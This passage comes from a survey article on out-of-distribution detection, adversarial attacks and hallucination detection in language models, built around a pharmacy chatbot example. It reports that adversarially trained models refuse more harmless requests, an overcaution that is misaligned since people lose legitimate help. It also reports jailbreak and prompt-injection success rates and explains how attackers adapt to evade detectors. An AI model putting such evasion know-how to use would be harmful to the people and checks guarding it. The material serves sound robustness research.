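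Another substitute is rewritten text, such as the Shakespearean sentences that Song and colleagues took from the benchmark DecodingTrust. The rewriting preserves the meaning, so researchers can isolate the effect of style. But Shakespeare's plays are all over the internet, so they are almost certainly in a model's training data.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used average perplexity to measure how unfamiliar statements became when they added typos, changed the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. For OLMo, whose training data are public, perplexity was highly correlated with how often short runs of words from the statements appeared in those data. This supports using perplexity to compare whole sets of text, but it doesn't show that perplexity can pick out a single odd message. Counts of short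 word runs are also themselves a measure of surface resemblance.

The last substitute is a narrow application, in which "familiar" means "part of this system's job". *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) takes this approach. It is the most practical of the three because the pharmacy can define its bot's job and collect examples. But it doesn't test whether an input is unlike the model's training data, since a message about Zelvoritan is part of the bot's job even though the name is new to the model.

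### Results on near and far data

Detection is much easier for far OOD data, which differ from the training data in both style and subject, than for near OOD data, which come from the same general area but belong to new categories. In an example from Liu, Zhan and colleagues, "I would like to make a transfer" is a familiar request and "What is in my bank accounts?" is near OOD. For a model trained on film reviews, a question about the first American in space would be far OOD.

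| Study and model | Score | AUROC, far OOD | AUROC, near OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhan and colleagues, LLaMA-7B | Mahalanobis distance | 0.99–1.00 | 0.90 |
| Liu, Zhan and colleagues, LLaMA-65B | Mahalanobis distance | 0.99–1.00 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Likelihood ratio | 1.00 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Shaheen and Mendelson, Gemma-2-9B | Feature transitions | 0.95–0.99 | 0.81–0.94 |
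| Shaheen and Mendelson, Gemma-2-9B | Likelihood ratio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.73–0.98 |

The LLaMA and Llama-2 results are from 2023 and 2024, and even the Gemma-2 models in the 2026 study are small and old compared with today's leading chatbots. The studies use different data, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. The gap between near and far data appears in all the studies.

Shaheen and Mendelson's method uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state down into a large set of features, few of them active at once. Many features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as company earnings. The method takes the ten strongest features at each layer of the model and learns from familiar text which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next. It classes an input with many unusual transitions as unfamiliar.

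This worked better than the likelihood ratio on AG News, a set of news articles in four categories. With one category as the familiar data and the rest as unfamiliar, the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, scored 0.88 to 0.98, compared with 0.73 to 0.82 for the ratio. But on CLINC150, which has 150 narrow kinds of request to an assistant, the same model scored only 0.74, compared with 0.87 for the ratio. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features are too coarse to separate so many similar requests. The larger model scored 0.84, still slightly worse than the ratio.

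Some of the apparent mistakes on near OOD data are reasonable. When business news was familiar and science and technology news was not, the science and technology articles that looked most familiar were mainly about technology companies' finances. One reported higher profits at Intel. The dataset labels this a technology story, but a reader could fairly call it business news, and no detector can be expected to cleanly separate categories that overlap.

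Good results on a few datasets may not carry over to other kinds of unfamiliar input. Hofmann and colleagues raise this concern about their own tests, which leave out a large share of the plausible kinds. They also expect unfamiliar data for testing large language models to be hard to find, because the training data are so broad.

### False alarms when unfamiliar input is rare

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 20 of the pharmacy's next 1,000 requests are unfamiliar, and its detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. It raises 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only about 16 per cent of its alarms are correct.

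The usual threshold makes this hard to avoid. It lets 95 per cent of familiar inputs pass, so the detector wrongly flags 49 of the 980 familiar requests. Even if it caught all 20 unfamiliar requests, most of its flags would be wrong. To catch 90 per cent of the unfamiliar requests and have at least half its flags correct, it could wrongly flag no more than 18 familiar ones, or less than 2 per cent.

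AUROC does not depend on how rare the abnormal cases are, so Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). AUPR is roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged over different thresholds. In one of Shaheen and Mendelson's far OOD tests, Gemma-2-2B had an AUROC of 0.985 but an AUPR of 0.64. AUPR depends on the mix of cases in the test, so the pharmacy would need to compute it on a test set with about the same proportion of unfamiliar requests as it really gets.

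Papers define FPR95, another common measure, in opposite ways. Liu, Owens and colleagues use it to mean the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when it accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones. Ganguly and colleagues use it to mean the share of safe inputs that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95 per cent of harmful ones. The second definition is closer to what the pharmacy's staff would notice.

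The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the bot does with a flagged question. If it looks up the drug in a database, 98 unnecessary searches hardly matter. If it declines to answer, 98 customers with ordinary questions go without help so that the bot can avoid guessing at 18 unfamiliar ones.

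## Is an adversarial input a kind of out-of-distribution input?

An adversarial input is sometimes out-of-distribution. An attacker may send the pharmacy's bot a string unlike anything in its training data, or an ordinary sentence that happens to make it fail. The attacker also adapts to the bot's responses. If a detector blocks one message, he can try another, while customers asking about Zelvoritan keep phrasing their questions in the same way. Methods built for unfamiliar input therefore only partly work against attacks.

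### Average loss and worst-case loss

Both kinds of robustness start from a loss, ℓ(f(x), y), which measures how bad the model's answer f(x) is when the right answer is y. In the simplest case it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A model has good OOD robustness if its expected loss is low on a shifted distribution, Q:

R_shift = E_Q [ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

E_Q means the average over examples drawn from Q. For adversarial robustness, let A(x) be the set of variants of x that the attacker may send, and P the distribution of the original inputs. What counts is the loss on the worst variant of each input:

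R_adv = E_P [ max ℓ(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ in A(x)

*On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presents two formulas of this kind side by side. In that paper, A(x) contains every change up to a fixed size, and the first formula averages over many possible shifts.

Taking the maximum makes a large difference. Suppose each of the pharmacy's questions has 20 allowed wordings, and the bot fails on each wording independently 5 per cent of the time. Its average accuracy is 95 per cent. An attacker who can try all 20 wordings gets a wrong answer unless the bot answers all of them correctly, which has a probability of 0.95²⁰, so the bot's accuracy under attack is about 36 per cent.

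The attacker's success also depends on whether the bot's failures on different wordings are independent. If the bot failed on all 20 wordings of one question in twenty and on no others, the attacker would leave its accuracy at 95 per cent. If it failed on exactly one wording of every question, he would reduce its accuracy to zero. Average accuracy is 95 per cent in all three cases, so the pharmacy can't work out the worst case from it, however many questions it tests.

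Some objectives lie between the two. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) minimise the worst expected loss over all distributions within a set distance of the training data. Their distance measure only allows distributions that reweight existing training examples, so in practice the method gives more weight to the hardest ones. The survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues goes further and takes a single maximum over both noise in the prompt and shifts in the data. This is tidy, but it prepares a model for the worst possible shift, which the pharmacy's customers are not trying to cause.

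We could also define Q as the distribution of inputs the attacker sends. Every attack is then a distribution shift by definition. But this Q depends on the model, and it changes whenever the pharmacy fixes a weakness.

### Fixed sets of altered text

The older tests for text measure robustness on a fixed list of altered examples. The best known is AdvGLUE, which Wang, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial GLUE* (2021). They applied 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark of language understanding. The tasks include judging whether a film review is positive and whether two questions mean the same thing. Some changes affect single words, others affect whole sentences, and people wrote some examples by hand.

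Such a test is fair only if the change leaves the right answer the same. Wang, Xu and colleagues threw out examples with more than 15 per cent of their words altered, kept those that several models got wrong, and had five people label them. Around 90 per cent of the machine-made examples had changed the meaning or misled the people too. ELECTRA-large, a strong model at the time, averaged 41.7 on the examples that passed, compared with 93.2 on the original GLUE.

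*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, introduced AdvGLUE++, a harder successor to AdvGLUE. Its texts were altered to fool three small open models, then used to test whether they also fool the larger ones. GPT-4 got 78.2 per cent right on AdvGLUE but only 55.6 per cent on the AdvGLUE++ texts made to fool Alpaca, one of the small models. Texts tuned against GPT-4 itself might have lowered its accuracy further.

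Part of the fall in accuracy may come from bad labels, though. GPT-4 got 23 per cent right on the duplicate-question task, where guessing would get about half. Changing one word can easily give two matching questions different meanings, and if the label isn't updated, the model's correct answer is marked wrong.

Wang, Hu and colleagues tested the first ChatGPT on both adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs. Attack success rates on AdvGLUE ranged from 18 to 40 per cent, lower than for any other model they tested. For out-of-distribution data they used product reviews and medical diagnoses published in 2022, after the period that ChatGPT's training data were thought to cover. ChatGPT scored 60.6 on the reviews and 20.2 on the diagnoses on F1, a measure out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms. These results are now out of date, and they never showed which problem was worse,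 because choosing among 50 diagnoses is hard even when the data are familiar.

### The attacker's budget

Chatbot testers have no labels to check, so they need another definition of a successful attack. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, uses a judge that compares the model's reply with the original harmful request. The judge does not see the attacker's reworded version, because the rewording may hide the harmful goal.

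The attack success rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong prompt injections. VentureBeat, a technology news site, gives figures from Anthropic's system card for the next version, Opus 4.6.

| Model and setting | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|
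| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | Not given | 57.1% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% after 200 |

If the attempts on Opus 4.5 had been independent, a 4.7 per cent chance of success each time would have given about a 38 per cent chance of at least one success after ten attempts and 99 per cent after a hundred. The real figures are lower, presumably because attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and always fail in others. The 20-wordings calculation is likely to be too high for the same reason.

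The success rate also depends on how it is counted. In a browser test by Anthropic, an attacker again had 100 attempts per environment, but only 8.0 per cent of all attacks on Opus 4.5 worked without safeguards, and 1.4 per cent with the newest ones. The share of environments in which at least one attack worked could be far higher.

Measured robustness also depends on whether the attack adapts to the defence. In *RobustBench*, a benchmark for image classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) warned that weak testing often made defences look better than they were. They adopted a standard set of attacks that had lowered the measured robustness of almost every defence it was tried on. They still invited others to submit attacks tailored to particular defences, because developers could learn to beat only the standard set.

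The same gap shows up in current chatbots. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed disguises almost never worked. Most successes came from attacks that revised their approach between attempts. The newer version was not always more robust.

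A good score against known attacks is therefore weak evidence about new ones. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reported prompt-injection results only for known attacks on one part of the system. Anthropic later reported stronger results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. But as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, testers regularly miss failures that appear after release, so even a clean result gives only partial assurance.

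Natural shift also has something like a budget, which is how far the data have moved. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that a model that does better under a mild shift can do worse under a slightly stronger shift of the same type. So one number is not enough to measure either kind of robustness. But the pharmacy can use this year's questions to estimate how odd next year's will be, whereas an attacker picks whatever strength works.

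### Treating attacks as outliers

The best-known evidence that the two problems overlap comes from image classifiers. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) used one score to detect both kinds of input. They computed a trained classifier's mean hidden state for each category, then measured an image's Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean. Their score was a weighted sum of these distances across several layers.

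The method worked well on a classifier of small photographs in ten categories, with an AUROC of 0.991 for detecting unfamiliar pictures of house numbers and between 0.916 and 0.999 for detecting four kinds of attack. Images altered to fool the classifier apparently produce unusual hidden states, even when they look normal to a person.

However, Lee and colleagues fitted the layer weights separately for each kind of abnormal image. When they used weights fitted to the simplest attack to detect the other attacks, the AUROC for one of them fell from 0.916 to 0.781. Using weights fitted to the simplest attack to detect unfamiliar pictures of scenes lowered the AUROC from 0.982 to 0.823 in a classifier with 100 categories, but only very slightly in the ten-category classifier. Both problems could be tackled with the same layer scores, but the best weights for combining them could differ considerably.

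Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) broke an earlier jailbreak detector with new attack prompts and built a replacement based on Mahalanobis distance. The replacement treats both harmless prompts and plainly worded harmful requests as normal, and the new attack prompts lay far from both. Such a detector detects manipulation more than harm. If someone simply asked the pharmacy's bot for an opioid without a prescription, the detector could classify the message as normal, and the bot would have to refuse it without the detector's help.

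Other work uses distribution shift to explain why attacks succeed. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) follows an established division of jailbreaks into two types. Some use kinds of input that were common in general training but rare in safety training, so the model can interpret the request but has not learned to refuse it. These inputs are out-of-distribution only with respect to safety training. The rest create a conflict between training goals, such as following instructions and staying safe, which doesn't require unfamiliar input.

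Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) observe in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a model can resist elaborate attacks and still comply with a simple rewording of a harmful request. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, usually starts from a small fixed set of harmful requests and looks for the worst small change to each. Hu and colleagues argue that this leaves out most of the ways people could naturally phrase such requests. They used a second language model to write many additional natural phrasings, and trained on these both with and without worst-case changes. The table gives attack success rates for Llama3-8B, a Meta model from 2024, on 100 harmful behaviours.

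| Training | Natural-sounding attack | Most successful of four other attacks | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None against attacks | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Worst-case changes only | 88% | 13% | 88% |
| Natural phrasings only | 23% | 88% | 88% |
| Both | 32% | 8% | 36% |

This seems to be the clearest evidence in either direction. Wider coverage of natural language and worst-case training close different gaps, and neither substitutes for the other. If attacks were just another kind of unfamiliar input, the results in the third row should be much better than they are. However, the natural-sounding attack came from the same kind of generator as the extra training prompts, so the model may have learned to recognise that generator's style.

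Hu and colleagues call the simple rewordings "in-distribution" in one place and "just outside the distribution observed during training" in another. Both descriptions are fair, because the rewordings are normal English but are missing from the safety training.

### Ordinary attacks and odd customers

An attack can look normal. In one example from *DecodingTrust*, replacing "experienced" with "skilled" made GPT-4 misjudge the sentiment of a sentence, and no detector could sensibly flag the word "skilled". *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) notes that attacks on language models mostly work through meaning and context, unlike the invisible changes that fool image classifiers. The fake manager's message also works this way, since the real manager could type the same words.

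Input can also be unusual without being adversarial. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added random keyboard errors to questions, without choosing them to cause failures, and the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in thinking mode fell by 14.7 percentage points. A customer typing on a cracked phone screen could make similar errors, and a pharmacy that treated every odd string as an attack would refuse to serve him.

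Detectors of harmful prompts also have trouble with unfamiliar input, because they too learn from examples. When *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) trained a detector on one collection of prompts and tested it on others, the detector's F1 fell by 4 to 8 points. One of the test collections, XSTest, includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which are a problem for any score based on similarity. For example, a question about how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler probably comes from a worried parent, but it shares most of its words with a question from somebody who means harm.

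The strongest reason to keep the two problems apart is that an attacker can aim at the detector. If the pharmacy rejects every message whose familiarity score s(x) is below the threshold γ, his task becomes

max ℓ(f(x′), y), over all x′ in A(x) with s(x′) ≥ γ

The attacker now looks for messages that fool the bot and also look familiar. A threshold that catches 90 per cent of last month's attacks may catch far fewer of next month's, even if it performs just as well on customers' unusual questions. The detector still helps because it removes part of A(x) and may make the search take more time or resources. But its AUROC on old attacks does not measure how much harder the search has become. Measuring that requires attacking the bot and the detector together.

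### Training against attacks and natural shift

If attacks and unfamiliar input made models fail for the same reason, training against attacks should also help with unfamiliar input. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, name a plausible shared cause, which is that models learn shortcuts. For example, a model may learn that a sentence containing "never" usually contradicts the one before. An attacker can exploit this by adding the word, but the shortcut also fails without an attacker on text where people use "never" differently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) accordingly lists adversarial training as a way to improve performance on unfamiliar data. It cites FreeLB, which adds small perturbations to a language model's input during training and improved generalisation in most of the cases tried.

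Research on images gives reason for doubt. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, showed in theory and in experiments that adversarial training can make a model rely more on shortcuts. For example, if most photographs of cows show them on grass, a model can use the grass to recognise cows. A small change might blur the cow's outline but can hardly hide the grass, so a model trained to withstand small changes may learn to rely on the grass. This makes it harder to attack but worse at recognising a cow on a beach. Whether this happens depends on the kind of change allowed and on how prominent the shortcut is. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 models and also found a trade-off between adversarial robustness and robustness to natural shift among models with the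 same architecture. Pre-training on more data improved robustness to natural shift.

For language models the evidence is thinner. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) tested two methods, one designed for attacks and one for unfamiliar input, on both problems. The two kinds of robustness were unrelated in Llama-2-7B, moved in opposite directions in Llama-2-13B and rose together in Mixtral, but each result rests on only a handful of points from four benchmarks. In Llama-2-13B, the method designed for attacks lowered accuracy on one set of attacks from 77 to 58 per cent and raised it on product reviews from 76 to 81 per cent. Because the method made the model worse at handling those attacks, this result reveals little about the side effects of a defence that works. Both methods rewrite or check the prompt,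 and neither uses adversarial training.

Whether a change makes a model more or less robust can depend on the attack used to test it. In one small result from *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), training BERT, an older language model, on a second dataset beforehand raised its accuracy from 78.0 to 80.8 per cent. It also raised the success rate of one attack from 25.4 to 33.0 per cent and lowered that of another from 66.7 to 64.1 per cent.

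For recent language models, the closest evidence on this question comes from the side effects of adversarial training that Hu and colleagues measured. After standard adversarial training, Llama3-8B scored almost the same on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (63.7 per cent, against 63.8 before), but it answered only 46 per cent of XSTest's harmless requests, down from 66 per cent. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues saw a similar side effect in one version of the same model, which resisted every attack in their test but scored only 65 per cent on 40 simple, harmless queries. Another version let through 1.25 per cent of attacks and did better on ordinary tasks than the method it was based on, so the size of the side effect can vary. Commercial models can show the same pattern. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more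 harmless ones.

Neither Hu and colleagues nor Zhang, Birrell and colleagues tested their trained models on a new subject or an unusual style, so their results don't show whether a bot trained this way would handle paracetamol questions in Shakespearean English better or worse. They do suggest that any damage would appear first as extra refusals. The bot would probably know as much about paracetamol as before, but it would be more likely to refuse to answer a parent who asks how much is dangerous for a toddler.

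## Is hallucination what a model does with unfamiliar input?

Unfamiliar input is one cause of hallucination, but not the only one, because models also give false answers to ordinary questions. The pharmacy's bot might invent a dose for Zelvoritan, which is new to it. It might also give the wrong interval between doses of paracetamol, although its training data probably contain the right answer thousands of times. If unfamiliar input caused most hallucinations, the pharmacy could prevent most of them with an OOD detector.

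### The argument from classifiers

A food classifier given a selfie still has to label it as a food. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) describes this forced choice as a kind of hallucination. Similarly, a language model asked about a dose will most likely answer with a dose, unless its training has made "I don't know" a probable reply.

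Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn. The model had presumably learned what a birthday looks like without learning Kalai's.

The example fits the argument well, except that the question itself is not unusual. Training data contain many sentences about when people were born, so a score such as perplexity could easily class the question as familiar. Only the answer is missing from the data, so a detector that uses the question alone may not flag it.

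### Turning NCI and fDBD into hallucination detectors

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues take the analogy with classifiers literally. The last step of a language model is a linear classifier whose labels are tokens. Each token v has a list of weights wᵥ and sometimes a bias bᵥ, and its logit is

wᵥ · z + bᵥ

where z is the model's final hidden state. The vocabulary can contain over 100,000 tokens, while an image classifier rarely has more than a few thousand labels, but the arithmetic is the same. A score made for classifiers can therefore be computed each time the model produces a token. The researchers adapted two such scores from OOD detection, NCI (short for "Neural Collapse-inspired") and fDBD ("fast decision-boundary-based detector").

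NCI measures how well the hidden state lines up with the weights of the token that has the highest logit, ĉ:

s_NCI(z) = w_ĉ · (z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖

Here μ is the mean hidden state over the training data. The score is high when the hidden state minus μ points clearly towards one token.

fDBD starts from the distance the hidden state would have to move before some other token, c, drew level with the top one:

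D(z, c) = |(w_ĉ − w_c) · z + (b_ĉ − b_c)| / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖

Suppose the only two tokens are "four", with weights (2, 0), and "two", with weights (0, 1). There are no biases, and the hidden state is (1, 1). The logits are 2 and 1, so they differ by 1. The weights differ by (2, −1), which has length √5, so the distance from the hidden state to the nearest point where the logits are equal is 1/√5, or about 0.45. Moving the hidden state that far, to (0.6, 1.2), makes both logits 1.2.

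This distance can change while the model's confidence stays the same. If the weights for "two" were (1, 0) instead, the logits would still be 2 and 1, and the probability of "four" would still be 73 per cent, but the distance would be 1.

The full score divides each distance by the distance from the mean, then averages over the k tokens with the next-highest logits:

s_fDBD(z) = (1/k) · Σ D(z, c) / ‖z − μ‖

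With the mean at (0, 0), the example scores 0.45/1.41, or about 0.32. The limit of k is meant to exclude absurd tokens, such as a stray symbol in the middle of a sentence, because the distance to them is nearly always large and carries little information.

Both scores need μ, which nobody outside the developer can compute and which would be very expensive even with the data. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues replace it with the point where the logits of all tokens are as nearly equal as possible, meaning that their variance is lowest:

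μ̂ = −(WᵀPW)⁺ WᵀPb

W contains the weights of every token, b contains the biases, P subtracts the average, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which is used when a matrix has no ordinary inverse. Llama-3.2-3B, the small Meta model in the main tests, has no biases, so b is zero and the expression reduces to the origin. There, every logit is zero and the model gives every token the same probability.

The last step is to average over the T tokens of the answer:

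S = (1/T) · Σ s(zₜ)

A low average marks the answer as a likely hallucination. As with perplexity, a long run of safe words could hide one shaky number.

### Results against perplexity and semantic entropy

One of the rival methods was semantic entropy, a popular score that requires several answers to the same question. The software groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "four hours" and "wait 4 hrs" fall into one cluster, and then computes

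SE = −Σ P(Cᵢ) · log P(Cᵢ)

where P(Cᵢ) is the probability of cluster i. If every answer means "four hours", the entropy is 0. If half mean four hours and half mean six, it is 0.69. High entropy suggests that the model is unsure.

The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing wrong answers from right ones on three reasoning benchmarks. CSQA has multiple-choice common-sense questions, such as where a revolving door would serve as a security measure (a bank). GSM8K has school-level math word problems, and AQuA has multiple-choice math questions.

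| Model | Score | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Semantic entropy | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | fDBD | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Perplexity | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Semantic entropy | 0.591 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | NCI | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
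| Qwen-2.5-7B | fDBD | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |
| Qwen-3-32B | Perplexity | 0.584 | 0.769 | 0.539 |
| Qwen-3-32B | NCI | 0.645 | 0.758 | 0.603 |
| Qwen-3-32B | fDBD | 0.657 | 0.806 | 0.654 |

fDBD beat perplexity every time, by between 0.03 and 0.11. It is also cheap, adding less than a millisecond to the 32 or so that Llama needs per token, whereas semantic entropy needs several complete answers. But an AUROC of 0.692 means that the score still ranks about three pairs in ten the wrong way round. The pharmacy could use it to choose which replies a person should check first, and not for much more than that.

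Semantic entropy may have done badly partly because it had only three answers per question, but more answers might not have helped much. SelfCheckGPT also compares several answers, and when Liu, Pourreza and colleagues increased its samples on AQuA from three to ten, its AUROC went from 0.660 to 0.665. Their explanation is that two correct solutions to a reasoning problem can take different routes, so it is hard to judge whether they agree.

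They also report that the advantage of NCI and fDBD can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions whose right and wrong answers are often only a few tokens long. This is awkward for the argument from classifiers, because one would expect OOD detection methods to do best on quiz questions. A model that fails one often lacks the fact, much as the food classifier lacks the right label.

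### Uncertainty and unfamiliarity

The questions in these tests come from standard benchmarks and weren't chosen for being out-of-distribution. The models also saw worked examples in the prompt before answering. The results therefore can't establish that unfamiliar questions cause hallucinations.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues also count every incorrect answer as a hallucination. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses seven, and she sells the rest for $2 each. A model that answers $16 instead of $18 has probably made a subtraction error, and the subject matter doesn't seem unfamiliar.

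Researchers who study classifiers call this task misclassification detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline was for detecting both out-of-distribution examples and misclassified ones, and a misclassified example can be familiar. The experiments on CSQA and GSM8K are closer to detecting misclassification. The way of measuring uncertainty carries over from OOD detection, and Liu, Pourreza and colleagues describe uncertainty as what the two problems have in common.

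Their substitute for μ supports this reading. The mean described the training data more directly than any other part of each score. When they estimated it from CSQA's training questions, NCI had an AUROC of 0.628, slightly below perplexity's. When they used the origin instead, the AUROC rose to 0.661. They argue, fairly, that the model's weights still reflect the training data, but the score no longer explicitly measures how closely a question resembles those data.

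A better test would sort questions by familiarity as well as by whether the model answers them correctly. Right answers to unfamiliar questions should look abnormal if the scores respond to unfamiliarity, and wrong answers to familiar questions should look abnormal if the scores respond to uncertainty.

### Hallucination detection as a set of hypothesis tests

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) borrows a statistical procedure from OOD detection rather than a score. It starts from the null hypothesis that the model is unlikely to hallucinate on a given prompt, then tests this with four existing scores, including semantic entropy, that measure how much the model's sampled answers disagree.

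To make the scores comparable, they turn each one into a p-value, using a calibration set of prompts that the model answers correctly:

q = (1 + number of calibration prompts scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration prompts)

If 9 out of 999 calibration prompts score at least as high as the new one, q is 10/1,000, or 0.01. The procedure then sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and flags the prompt if, for any j, the j-th smallest is no greater than

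α / [(1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)] · j/K

where α is the false alarm rate that the user will accept and ε is a safety margin. With four scores, α at 10 per cent and the margin ignored, the cut-offs are about 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. One very abnormal score is enough to raise the flag, and so are four moderately abnormal ones.

With enough calibration prompts, the false alarm rate will very probably stay at or below α. Li and colleagues used 1,000 in their main experiments, which they acknowledge is too few for a strong guarantee. They set the cut-offs by trial and error to get the rate they wanted.

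Combining the scores made detection more reliable. At a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, a simple measure of word overlap was the best single score for two of the four models on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, but the worst for all four on TriviaQA. The combined method was always the best or within about five percentage points of the best. Its AUROC ranged from 0.829 to 0.966.

Semantic entropy on its own scored between 0.811 and 0.948 here, far above its results on the reasoning benchmarks. The answers were shorter, and Li and colleagues sampled 20 per prompt. Their labels probably helped too, because a prompt counts as free of hallucination only if at least 18 of the 20 answers resemble the reference answer. If the answers disagree widely, several must fail to resemble it, so disagreement affects the label as well as the semantic entropy.

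The calibration set also changes what "normal" means. In OOD detection, normal inputs are those that resemble the training data. Here they are prompts the model answers correctly, so a prompt is abnormal if it produces unusual disagreement, whether or not it resembles the training data.

Li and colleagues point out another difference: a language model can give different outputs for the same input. The question about Kalai's birthday produced three different dates in three attempts. A question is equally familiar on every attempt, so familiarity can't explain why a model gets it right once and wrong the next time.

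### Falsehoods that the model learned

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The paper distinguishes two reasons why a model might fail. It may not have learned a skill well enough from its training data, as when OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14,812 to 1241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). Or it may have learned a false claim because people often write it, as when GPT-3 answered that cracking your knuckles a lot can lead to arthritis.

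They call the second kind of answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is probable under the training distribution. Bang and colleagues also note that the falsehoods that TruthfulQA tests for often appear in training data. If a customer asks the pharmacy's bot whether antibiotics cure a cold, both the question and the wrong answer may be common in its training data.

The two explanations predict different effects of model size. A larger model fits its training data better, so it should make fewer mistakes in multiplication but repeat more myths. The largest models of 2021 were generally the least truthful on these questions, and the largest in one family was 17 per cent less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Larger models did better on control questions that had the same form but didn't involve a misconception, so the form of the questions probably didn't cause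 the decline.

These scores are out of date. The best model was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a person, but developers have since trained many of the myths out of their models. Lin and colleagues also built the benchmark adversarially, keeping 437 questions that GPT-3 did not consistently get right and using that experience to write the other 380, so some questions may exploit weaknesses such as trouble with odd syntax. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) found missing and outdated answers in the answer key and updated 238 entries.

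NCI had an AUROC of 0.682 on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 0.638 for perplexity. If models repeated myths with complete confidence, a measure of uncertainty should be useless there. One possible reason it did better than that is that the training data contain corrections as well as myths, which would make both answers fairly probable. NCI may also have mostly caught mistakes unrelated to misconceptions, which a single AUROC can't separate from repeated myths.

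### Errors that need no unfamiliar input

A model trained only on true statements can still produce false ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* for models that have been through only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text.

They divide all plausible texts into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E. The proof imagines a quiz in which half the texts come from the training distribution and half are random errors. The model's verdict on a text is "valid" if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Let err_iiv be the share of the quiz it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and err the share of its own output that is false. Then

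err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total probability the training distribution gives them.

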